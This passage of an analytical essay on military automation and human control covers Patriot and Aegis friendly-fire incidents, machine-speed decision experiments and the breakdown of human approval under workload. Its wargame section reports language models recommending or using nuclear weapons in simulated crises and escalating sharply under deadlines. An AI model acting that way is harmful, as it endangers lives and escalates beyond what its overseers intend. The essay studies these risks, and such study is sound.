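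Central Command gave a different version. As The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarised it, one battery took the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, the command post agreed, and a second battery independently reached the same conclusion. Each report made the others more confident, and the command post ordered two missiles launched, so on this account a person deliberately gave the order to fire. Hawley's version better explains how a jet could be mistaken for a missile, which Central Command's summary leaves unexplained, and his team had read documents from the boards of inquiry. The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to, since Hawley says the order to bring launchers to ready was tantamount to an order to engage.

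Either way, the extra human step did not save the pilot. If Hawley is right, the director either did not know or had forgotten what the order would set off. If Central Command is right, the soldiers treated a second Patriot battery as confirmation of the first, although both used the same kind of radar and software and could make the same mistake. False tracks were a known problem. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a battery, described operators seeing incoming missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as missiles (*Patriot = H.A.L.?*, 2004, a summary of a CBS investigation).

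The Defense Science Board traced part of the problem to the ratio of friendly to hostile objects. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine missiles. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would classify 99.995% of friendly flights correctly but still label about two of them as missiles. Those two would make up nearly a fifth of everything labelled a missile, alongside the nine real ones. If there had been 900 missiles instead of nine, the same error rate would have made friendly aircraft only about one in 450. The board noted that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it met few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

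### Out of the fight

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from the Air Force controller. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, and that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Patriot faced no more ballistic missiles and did not fire again in that campaign.

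So a military did return to human authority in the middle of a war, because a machine was killing people on its own side. This fits the earlier point that premise (5), that a state will keep a drifting system, weakens as the drift becomes severe and obvious. The commanders did not know that the missile attacks had stopped, so they were accepting a risk to troops on the ground while the coalition still worried about chemical warheads.

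The risk was modest, though. In the two weeks before the restriction, Iraq had fired nine missiles that needed intercepting, or four to five a week, while the coalition flew about 1,400 sorties a day. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so restricting Patriot against aircraft took away no protection that was needed. Baghdad fell a week after White's death. Had Iraq been firing fifty missiles a day, the same order would have exposed bases and ports to most of them, and the Air Force might have decided differently. Premise (4) concerns a rival whose own systems fight at machine speed, which Iraq's did not.

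It probably also helped that the Air Force controlled the restriction while the Army operated the batteries. Air Force pilots were flying past Patriots every day, and one of them had already shot at a battery. A service reviewing its own weapon might have been slower to restrict it. The radars and computers also stayed on, and people took back only the authority to fire. This was the milder fallback described earlier, in which a person approves each proposal, with the added delay of asking someone outside the battery.

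Some of the change outlasted the war. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force kept authority over any Patriot shot. The Army also replaced the clumsy standby arrangement with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley calls this a step back from fully automated operation. Under the old arrangement, the person ordering launchers to ready could not see what the order would lead to, whereas under Weapon Safe operators consent to the shot itself.

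Experts disagreed about how much to change after the accidents. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, and Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, told SpaceNews that operators could have more say without adding much time. Baker Spring, of the Heritage Foundation, hoped that the accidents would not lead to changes that slowed future operations. The Tornado shootdown fits Coyle's view better, because the crew that fired had a minute to decide and used little of it. But more control did not by itself make operators good at using it. In an operational test of software written partly to fix the 2003 problems, Hawley's team found that friendly-fire errors were still far too frequent.

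### Aegis and Phalanx at sea

Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, monitors the airspace around a ship and controls the ship's weapons (American Homefront Project, 2025). Crews can set rules in advance for which threats the system may engage automatically and which need a person's approval. In the system's worst accident, a person made the decision to fire.

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner bound for Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. He authorised the missiles about seven minutes after the plane took off. The Navy's inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had misread its data.

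Patriot crews in Iraq accepted wrong information from their software, while the crew of the Vincennes reported the opposite of what their computer correctly showed. Returning a decision to people therefore replaces one kind of error with another, and which is worse depends on the quality of the software and the state of the crew. Hawley notes that researchers discussed the Vincennes widely, but he found no mention of it in the Army's assessments of how soldiers would work with Patriot.

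The Navy made a similar mistake in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributed the error to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group and a crew that did not push back hard enough on the captain's decision to fire. Investigators judged that decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to The Washington Times (2025).

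Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes what led to the incident. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had gone down for about three hours that evening, the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, and people on the cruiser believed that all friendly planes had landed. After the first report, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Two decades earlier, the Defense Science Board had complained of the same poor identification equipment and poor sharing of the air picture. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed the identification equipment after it failed in many exercises.

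Two friendly-fire cases from 2026 are less informative because too little is public about how they happened. On 2 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian air and missile attacks, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said that an investigation was under way. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) reported that many people suspected a Patriot battery, while anonymous officials had blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses but gives no cause. On 6 December, the US military said that "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft had brought down an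 F-16 two days earlier (Phillips, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, 2026). Because an aircraft fired the shot, this case provides no evidence so far about automated air defence.

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence, gives people far less time to intervene than Aegis does. Its range is only about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in five seconds. In its automatic mode the gun searches for targets, identifies those that threaten the ship and opens fire. Navies kept the gun even after it hit friendly forces by mistake. In 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of radar decoys that the battleship USS Missouri had launched, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. In a 1996 exercise a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American attack plane that was towing a practice target. The crew ejected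 safely.

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. Switching it on might not have been enough, because the ship's structure blocked the gun in the direction the missiles came from, and the crew would also have had to turn the ship. The attack still shows the danger of a standby order when a missile does arrive, a situation the Patriot units under such an order in April 2003 did not face.

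### Iron Dome and Golden Dome

Israel's Iron Dome has defended towns against short-range rockets since 2011. Its radar works out where each rocket will land, and its software ignores those heading for open ground. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that Patriot units also left six Iraqi missiles alone in 2003 because of where they would fall. Iron Dome's operators supervise the system and can intervene, but a barrage gives them little time to consider individual rockets, so the main human decision is the earlier choice of which places to protect.

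Rockets, like mortar bombs, are hard to mistake for manned aircraft, but in 2021 Iron Dome shot down one of Israel's own small drones. Towns beside Gaza get about 15 seconds of warning, so many more rockets would land if crews had to examine each one. Even so, Israel lived under rocket fire for years before Iron Dome was deployed in 2011, relying on sirens and shelters. Losing the system would lead to more deaths and disrupt daily life, but it would not by itself mean military defeat. Arguments for premise (4) can obscure this distinction because they equate any serious loss of speed with losing the war.

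Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would bring back Safeguard's problem on a much larger scale. The plan includes orbiting interceptors that would hit long-range missiles while their engines are still burning. If the engines burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect the launch and establish its course, and the nearest interceptor needs 120 seconds to arrive, 15 seconds remain for a decision. These numbers are illustrative, but unless the interceptors are very close, nobody will have time to consult a senior commander or the president. Before the launch, someone would have to authorise the system to fire. Interceptors that strike later, while the warheads coast through space for perhaps twenty minutes, would leave time for a person to decide.

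The ratio of harmless to hostile objects that led to Patriot's mistakes would be worse here. Countries and companies make more than 250 orbital launches a year, and in peacetime no nuclear missiles are flying at the United States. If the system stayed in automatic mode through a peacetime year, every shot it took would be a mistake, and the target might be a Russian or Chinese rocket carrying a satellite. Launch notices and the locations of known spaceports would help the software tell space launches from attacks. Keeping automatic mode off except in a crisis would be safer, but switching it on would then be dangerous, and an enemy might read it as preparation for war.

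### Where the precedent stops

These systems are all defensive, and the incoming missile's speed determines how quickly they must act. The Tornado's apparent speed would have been the same whether an AI or a person had launched the supposed missile. Air defence is therefore good evidence that some decisions leave no time for people, but much weaker evidence about whether the faster of two competing command systems wins. In that contest, each side can shorten the other's decision time by acting faster itself.

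Air defence systems also protect a limited area, and people decide when to turn them on. A commander can therefore keep friendly aircraft away from a Patriot battery or order the battery to hold fire while they pass. The Tornado followed the published route home, but the people who wrote the procedures had not accounted for the batteries' positions. Better planning might have kept the aircraft out of range. Planners cannot set similar routes for every civilian car and ambulance on a front hundreds of kilometres long.

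Most of the objects that these systems are meant to hit have nobody on board. The Pentagon's autonomous-weapons directive builds on this by exempting certain weapons from its extra review if operators supervise them, if they defend bases or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and if they select equipment, not people, as targets. Unlike a system that intercepts rockets, targeting software on the ground has to account for civilians and for people who are wounded or surrendering, and often for objects that a camera sees only in part.

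The least obvious limit of this precedent is that the Air Force could easily tell Patriot had gone wrong. Friendly missiles brought down two planes, and within days everybody who mattered knew it. Friendly fire is about the most visible form of agency loss. The commander in the opening example gets no such warning, because every gun her drones destroy belongs to the enemy, and the logs do not show why the software chose it over a rocket launcher.

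## Whether the faster side wins

Air defence cannot settle premise (2), that the faster side wins, because shooting down a missile is not a contest over which side decides faster. Few people dispute the premise for a single exchange of fire, but the case against going back to human command depends on it holding for a whole war.

### Inside the opponent's cycle

John Boyd, who devised the OODA loop, began with air combat in the Korean War. American pilots claimed to have shot down about ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every F-86 they lost, although the MiG climbed faster and flew higher. Boyd thought the F-86 won because its canopy gave the pilot a better view and its powered controls let him switch manoeuvres faster. After a few switches, the MiG pilot was responding to a manoeuvre the F-86 had already finished.

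Boyd later extended the idea to whole armies. A side that keeps changing the situation faster than its opponent can understand it gets "inside" the opponent's cycle. The opponent's orders then arrive too late to fit the situation, units stop trusting them, and command breaks down. This makes the OODA loop a theory of how a side can win a war without destroying most of the enemy's forces.

The fall of France in 1940 fits the theory well. German infantry crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May. That evening the local French commander had two infantry regiments and two tank battalions for a counterattack, while the Germans had no tanks across the river. He waited for orders, and his units moved slowly along crowded roads in the dark. They attacked the next morning, as the first German tanks were arriving over a new bridge, and lost within hours. France had started the campaign with more tanks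 than Germany, but it asked for an armistice five weeks after the crossing.

Writers on AI have taken the theory further. In a 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, Junichi Fukuda argued that the side that fields many autonomous systems and completes the loop at machine speed will have an overwhelming advantage.

Boyd's evidence from the F-86 is weaker than it first appeared. Many of its pilots had fought in the Second World War, so their skill may explain much of their success, and later research lowered their kill ratio, especially against Soviet pilots. Boyd also gave most weight to orientation, the step of making sense of what one sees, so by his standard a computer that completes the loop in a second with a false picture of the battle is not ahead. The Germans at Sedan were fast because officers near the front could act without asking permission,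 so their speed came from delegating to people.

### Computers as fighter pilots

The most direct contests of speed between people and machines have been dogfights. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five rounds. It often flew straight at him and fired just before the two aircraft passed, a shot that Air Force training rules restrict because of the risk of collision. The conditions favoured the program, which constantly received its opponent's exact position, and the rules allowed only guns.

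Programs like this were flying real aircraft within three years. In September 2023 the X-62A, a modified F-16 under computer control, flew dogfights over California against an F-16 with a human pilot. Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A but never had to take over. The Air Force did not say who won. In 2025 software from the German company Helsing flew a Swedish Gripen E in long-range practice fights. That year two American prototypes of uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, also made their first flights.

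The 2020 result is good evidence for premise (2) in a close-range gunfight, but the program both reacted faster and aimed better, so the trials cannot separate the effects of the two. At long range, the outcome depends more on which side has the longer-range radar and missiles. None of the programs had to work out whether the other aircraft was hostile, which Patriot crews got wrong in 2003.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

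Planning is a harder test of premise (2), because people have time to plan and a faster planner might still get ahead of them. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, software developers spent about two weeks working alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons during an operation, and building tools to help them.

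American and Canadian battle managers took part in the first experiment in April. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) reported faster and better decisions but included no figures. The Air Force later claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

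In the second experiment, that summer, six companies and one military team built tools to choose the best weapon for a given target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, about 400 times as fast per option. He added that some of the AI tools' options would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) nevertheless reported that the software was as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if the human teams made about as many errors.

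Somebody has to check the options for those errors, and if an officer needed two minutes for each, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three of their own. Checking only three would take six minutes, which would make the team about two and a half times as fast as before instead of 400 times. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, more than any staff could read.

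The machines did best in the third experiment, in September. Teams of American, Canadian and British personnel planned operations such as long-range strikes and the relocation of aircraft from a damaged base. Henley (2026) reported for the Air Force, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that the people took about 19 minutes per plan and that evaluators judged 48% of their plans workable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were workable. Unlike the rival machines Robert Work had worried about, which decide faster but worse, the best tool was both faster and better than the people.

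Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had chosen unfamiliar problems, given people about 20 pages to absorb beforehand, and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations but not the other kinds of warfare in the problems, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The company behind the best tool had prepared all the data by hand so that its software could read them. Generating options is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If each step took 19 minutes, cutting one to a minute would shorten the whole process by about 7%. Developers could automate the other steps too, but the Air Force has not yet measured the result.

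Weather also complicates the comparison. It caused some of the errors in the second experiment, but the simulation in the third could not fully represent it, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% figure may be partly due to the third experiment removing a difficulty that had caused the earlier tools to fail.

The larger limitation is that evaluators scored the plans on whether they were workable, and no enemy fought back. A staff that produces a good plan in one minute has 18 minutes more than a slower staff, but the experiments could not measure how much those minutes would help in a fight. Henley reported in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a later round, under a Space Force officer, moved on to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those problems are closer to what commanders face, but her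 account gives no figures for speed or quality.

### Speed, judgement and ammunition

In answer to Work's question, speed makes up for worse decisions only while an army has ammunition to spare. Suppose one army's software orders 60 strikes a day and half of them hit useful targets, while another army's staff orders 20 and 18 of them do. If both have plenty of ammunition, the fast army hits 30 useful targets a day and the careful one hits 18. If each has only 20 rounds a day, the fast army hits 10 and the careful one still hits 18. At 36 rounds a day each, both hit 18.

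Early in the war in Ukraine, Ukrainian gunners used mapping software that reportedly cut the time between spotting a target and firing from about twenty minutes to about one. But faster targeting could not make up for Ukraine's frequent shortages of ammunition. In the winter of 2023–24, while American aid was stuck in Congress, Russian guns fired several times as many shells as Ukrainian ones, and Ukraine gave up the town of Avdiivka in February. Much of the war has depended on which side could make or obtain more weapons and replace more soldiers.

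Cheap drones weaken this objection. Ukraine builds them by the million, and when weapons are that plentiful, the limit is the number of people available to find targets and fly the drones. CSIS counts three to six people per strike, and software that reduces that number will let an army use drones it could not otherwise fly. In that case the software mainly saves labour. It could do so slowly enough for a person to approve each strike, so this advantage does not by itself require machine speed.

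Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay use economics to argue that as machine learning makes prediction easier, the things people use alongside it become more valuable. In war these are good data and judgement, meaning decisions about which outcomes matter. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. They expect uncertainty and organisational friction rather than the fast robotic wars others expect. They also expect enemies to attack an army's data and judgement, for instance by planting false information. In an earlier version of the argument, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they called human judgement a strategic liability as well as an organisational strength.

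The commander in the opening example has this problem. Her software predicts well but is bad at judging which guns to destroy, so speeding it up would only destroy more of the wrong ones.

AI has changed a great deal since 2022, and the best tool in the third DASH experiment went well beyond prediction by drafting whole plans. But people had supplied the commander's intent and cleaned the data, so the tool did best when both of the things Goldfarb and Lindsay call scarce were in good supply. An enemy who jammed sensors and set out decoys would make the data much worse, and nobody has published results from an experiment of this kind that included such an enemy.

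American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 show how fast decisions based on poor data can waste force. The targeting relied heavily on intercepted satellite phone calls, which located a caller only roughly. On 7 April a B-1 bomber hit a building in Baghdad about twelve minutes after its crew received the coordinates. Saddam Hussein was not there, and the bombs killed civilians. Human Rights Watch found that all 50 acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders failed to kill the people they aimed at. Slower strikes would also have missed, since the leaders kept moving, but the Americans lacked information that acting faster could not supply.

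People also cite Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American military exercise that mixed live forces with simulation, as proof that a low-technology enemy can beat a networked one. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the commander of a Persian Gulf state. He sent orders by motorcycle courier and launched aircraft with light signals, which left the Americans little to intercept. He attacked first, with massed cruise missiles and small boats, and sank sixteen American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do afterwards.

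Officers who ran the exercise answered that thousands of live troops were waiting to train, and that the simulation had placed the ships unrealistically close to shore. Even if the result was fair, it is poor evidence that slowness can win. Van Riper struck before the Americans expected it, and his subordinates could act on his general intent without waiting for detailed orders. His side was faster in Boyd's sense, though its equipment was slower. The exercise therefore suggests that a military without AI could still be quick enough to win, at least if it attacks first and chooses the moment.

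### Flash crashes and trading halts

Speed can also harm the side that has it. Paul Scharre's fear of a "flash war" draws on the crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. That afternoon a trader set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, using an automated program. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them to each other within seconds. Each program was following its rule, but the resales raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster although there were few new buyers.

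Between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m. the program sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, about 9%. At 28 seconds past 2.45, the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and prices then steadied. According to FIA, the futures industry's association, such a pause gives people and programs time to submit new orders, which the exchange can match against the sales already waiting. This one worked because some investors wanted to buy at low prices. But it covered only that exchange, and over the next few minutes some shares elsewhere traded for a cent. The stock exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

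Two militaries could fall into a similar loop. Suppose each side answers an attack with one 20% larger. After 26 responses, the attacks are more than 100 times their original size. If officials take six hours over each response, this takes six and a half days, and somebody will probably notice and call the other government. If software responds every 30 seconds, it takes 13 minutes. This could happen without either government wanting it, even though neither side's rule looks reckless on its own.

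A trading halt works because the exchange sees every order, has authority over every trader and stops them all at the same instant, so nobody loses by stopping. Nobody has that power over two armies. A commander who pauses alone lets the enemy strike without reply, and cannot easily tell whether the other side has paused too. Exchanges can also correct some of the damage by cancelling trades afterwards, which is impossible after a strike that has killed people. Regulators could demand records from all the traders involved in the crash of 6 May 2010, but still needed almost five months to publish their findings, in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (30 September 2010). Two enemies would have to understand their own flash war while it was happening, with much less information.

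No flash war has happened, and physical distance makes a complete one unlikely. A sell order on a stock market takes effect at once, but aircraft and ships need hours to reach a fight, and missiles need minutes. Officials could use that time if they knew what was happening. The danger is greater in cyber operations and among forces already within range of each other, such as two fleets in the same strait.

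One side can also partly protect itself without the other's agreement. In the example above, if one side's software had a ceiling on the size of its responses, the exchange would level off at 20% above that ceiling. The side with the ceiling would take slightly more damage than it inflicted, but it would have time to find out why. Expert players in a tabletop wargame by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China rejected or broke them, Breaking Defense reported, because the rules would still make accidents and unwanted escalation less likely.

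### Wargames with autonomous systems

RAND, an American research organisation, tested how such escalation might look in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). People played China, the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where all four had AI and autonomous weapons, and chose how much autonomy to give their systems. In Fukuda's account, a Chinese AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China stopped Japanese civilian ships from leaving port and sank an unmanned cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent drones to hunt China's submarines. China shot the drones down, and the allies then sank a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths. China answered with a missile attack on the allied fleet, which withdrew, and China declared victory.

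Yuna Wong, who led the project, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the sequence Fukuda describes, however, misunderstanding contributed at least as much as speed. The American players had time to consider the lone destroyer but could not work out what it meant, and China's players may have thought that sinking uncrewed vessels carried little risk.

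The game offers some support for premise (2) as well. China left many decisions to AI, while Japan and the United States kept people in charge of decisions and put machines at risk. That arrangement was less likely to escalate, but it let China set the pace. The allies escalated more slowly and ended the game in retreat. This was only one game, and other players might have ended it differently.

Later researchers replaced the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight AI-run nations interact over 14 simulated days in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, from trade deals to nuclear attack. All eight nations in a game used the same model, and the researchers ran ten games for each of five models in each of three scenarios. None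 of the models significantly reduced tensions over a game, and some escalated suddenly. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and none of the actions of GPT-4 and Claude 2. They made up about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. On each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever made a concession. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. It happened twice more because the simulation randomly made some actions more extreme than the model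 intended.

The result of Payne's games that matters most for machine-speed war is the effect of deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, because it escalated sharply when it was about to lose. A model that seems restrained in an unhurried test may therefore act differently in fast fighting, where every decision has a deadline. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

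In a larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. All five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation questions, so an officer who asks a model for advice in a crisis might get a different recommendation by asking again. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same crisis in different languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

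The design of a game may account for much of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let AI players set their own goals and describe their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The two sides avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was told to settle a border dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not know which change mattered. If the assigned goal did, the peaceful games are not very reassuring, because a military at war also gives its systems goals.

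None of the games with language models tests premise (2). In Payne's games the two sides moved simultaneously, so neither was faster, and in Jensen's there was no opponent. The games also offer little comparison with people, though Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The games do give a reason to doubt that a military would want the decisions its fastest systems might make.

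### From one engagement to a war

In a single engagement, premise (2) is mostly right. When two aircraft or drones of similar quality meet, the one that acts first usually wins, and the AlphaDogfight program's quick shots are an example. But better sensors or longer range can outweigh faster action, and shooting early doesn't help if the target is wrong.

In a battle, which may last hours or days, speed helps the side that has more targets and weapons than its staff can pair. The slower side can reduce that advantage by spreading out, hiding, building decoys or jamming the other side's data links. The United States used AI-assisted targeting in its 2026 war with Iran, but it also had far more aircraft and bombs than Iran, so that war is a poor test of what speed contributed.

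Over a campaign of weeks or months, supplies and replacements matter more, and the slower side has time to learn. Ukraine's offensive around Kharkiv in September 2022 shows that speed can still help. Ukrainian forces broke through thin Russian lines and recaptured about 12,000 square kilometres within weeks, before Russia could bring up enough troops to stop them. People planned and led that offensive. Russia responded by mobilising several hundred thousand men, which helped it hold the front.

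Being faster has often not been enough to win a long war. In 1941 Germany attacked the Soviet Union with the methods that had beaten France a year earlier. Its army reached the outskirts of Moscow within six months and took about three million prisoners, but the Soviet Union kept raising new armies, and Germany lost the war. The Soviet Union survived being slower because, unlike France, it had territory to give up and the men and factories to replace its losses.

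Some wars end before any of this can matter. On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and the war was over within a week. In a war that short, losing the first battle can mean losing the war, so premise (4), that going back to human command means accepting defeat, is most plausible in such wars. The Israeli pilots followed a plan that people had prepared over years, so this example shows the advantage of surprise more than of fast decisions. But a small state, or a large one defending an island that an enemy could seize in days, has good reason to fear a slow start. It also has to decide how much to rely on AI before it knows whether the war will be short.

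## Human approval that no longer checks anything

Premise (3) is that a state does not preserve control by having a person approve each action its fast AI systems propose. Such approval is an obvious compromise for a state that cannot tell whether its next war will be short, because it lets the state keep those systems.

### The chocolate factory

Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, defend the premise in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an article that appears to date from 2024. Its title comes from an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend have to wrap chocolates on a moving conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they eat the chocolates they miss or hide them in their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt sped up.

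Hill and Gerras are responding to the official American position, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, summed up in 2023 as "always a human responsible for the use of force". That position assumes that people and machines are good at different things and so perform better together than either does alone. Hill and Gerras reply that good judgement also needs good conditions, which they expect an intense war to ruin in three steps. First, sensors, drones and networks create more decisions, and more complicated ones, at a pace that people do not set. Then the decisions pile up in front of the people who must approve them. Finally, those people improvise to clear the backlog.

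Suppose software proposes 100 strikes an hour to a staff of four, and a proper review takes six minutes. The staff can review 40 an hour, so the queue grows by 60. Hill and Gerras expect that asking for help will often fail because everybody else is just as busy, and they say giving up goes against military culture. That leaves improvising, which they describe in three forms. The staff could bundle the proposals, examining one in three and approving the whole group. They could defer to the machine and spend about two minutes on each proposal. Or they could change the machine's settings, for example to release the 60 highest-rated strikes each hour without human approval. Any of these would clear the queue, and after bundling or deferring, the staff could still report that a person had approved every strike.

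Changes to the settings can be the hardest to notice. An officer might give a type of decision a lower priority, allow more time for it, or cut the detail shown on the screen. Each change helps that officer, but other units' plans may depend on the old setting. Hill and Gerras draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that small errors grow into large accidents in systems whose parts depend closely on one another. They expect such shortcuts to become routine because each one solves an urgent problem at once and causes trouble only later.

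This is a forecast, and its only evidence from war is two accounts from Gaza. It also dismisses adding reviewers too quickly. Ten reviewers could keep up with 100 proposals an hour, and a headquarters can probably find six more officers. More importantly, Hill and Gerras assume that nobody can slow the flow of proposals. Although the enemy sets the pace in missile defence, an attacker running a bombing campaign sets its own. A commander who gets more proposals than her staff can check can strike fewer targets, although premise (2), that the faster side wins, gives her a reason not to.

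### Too little to do

People also supervise machines badly when they have almost nothing to do. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed targets late in their shifts. He had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours as it moved round a blank dial in small steps, and respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half-hour. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation makes this worse. Designers hand a task to a machine because people are unreliable, then ask people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. By then they are out of practice, and the cases left to them are the hardest.

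A human supervisor can also start paying attention too late to intervene. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber employed a safety driver to watch the road, but she was looking at her phone and glanced up only about a second before the crash. Even a supervisor who is watching the screen has to work out what the machine has been doing before she can correct it.

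Patriot crews face the same problem. Hawley quotes a general who described their day as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if its manual calls for human supervision. A crew that cannot tell when the software is wrong has no grounds for stopping it. Two batteries with identical equipment could therefore differ in whether anyone is really supervising the system.

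### Following bad advice

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. People miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, or they do something wrong because the machine recommended it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and two colleagues had students perform a simple simulated flight, some of them with a computer that flagged events needing a response. Students using the computer caught 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without one caught 97% of the same events. When the computer recommended an action that the other instruments contradicted, about 65% of the students using it followed the recommendation.

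In a related 1998 simulator study, experienced airline pilots received a false engine-fire message. All of them shut the engine down, although other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

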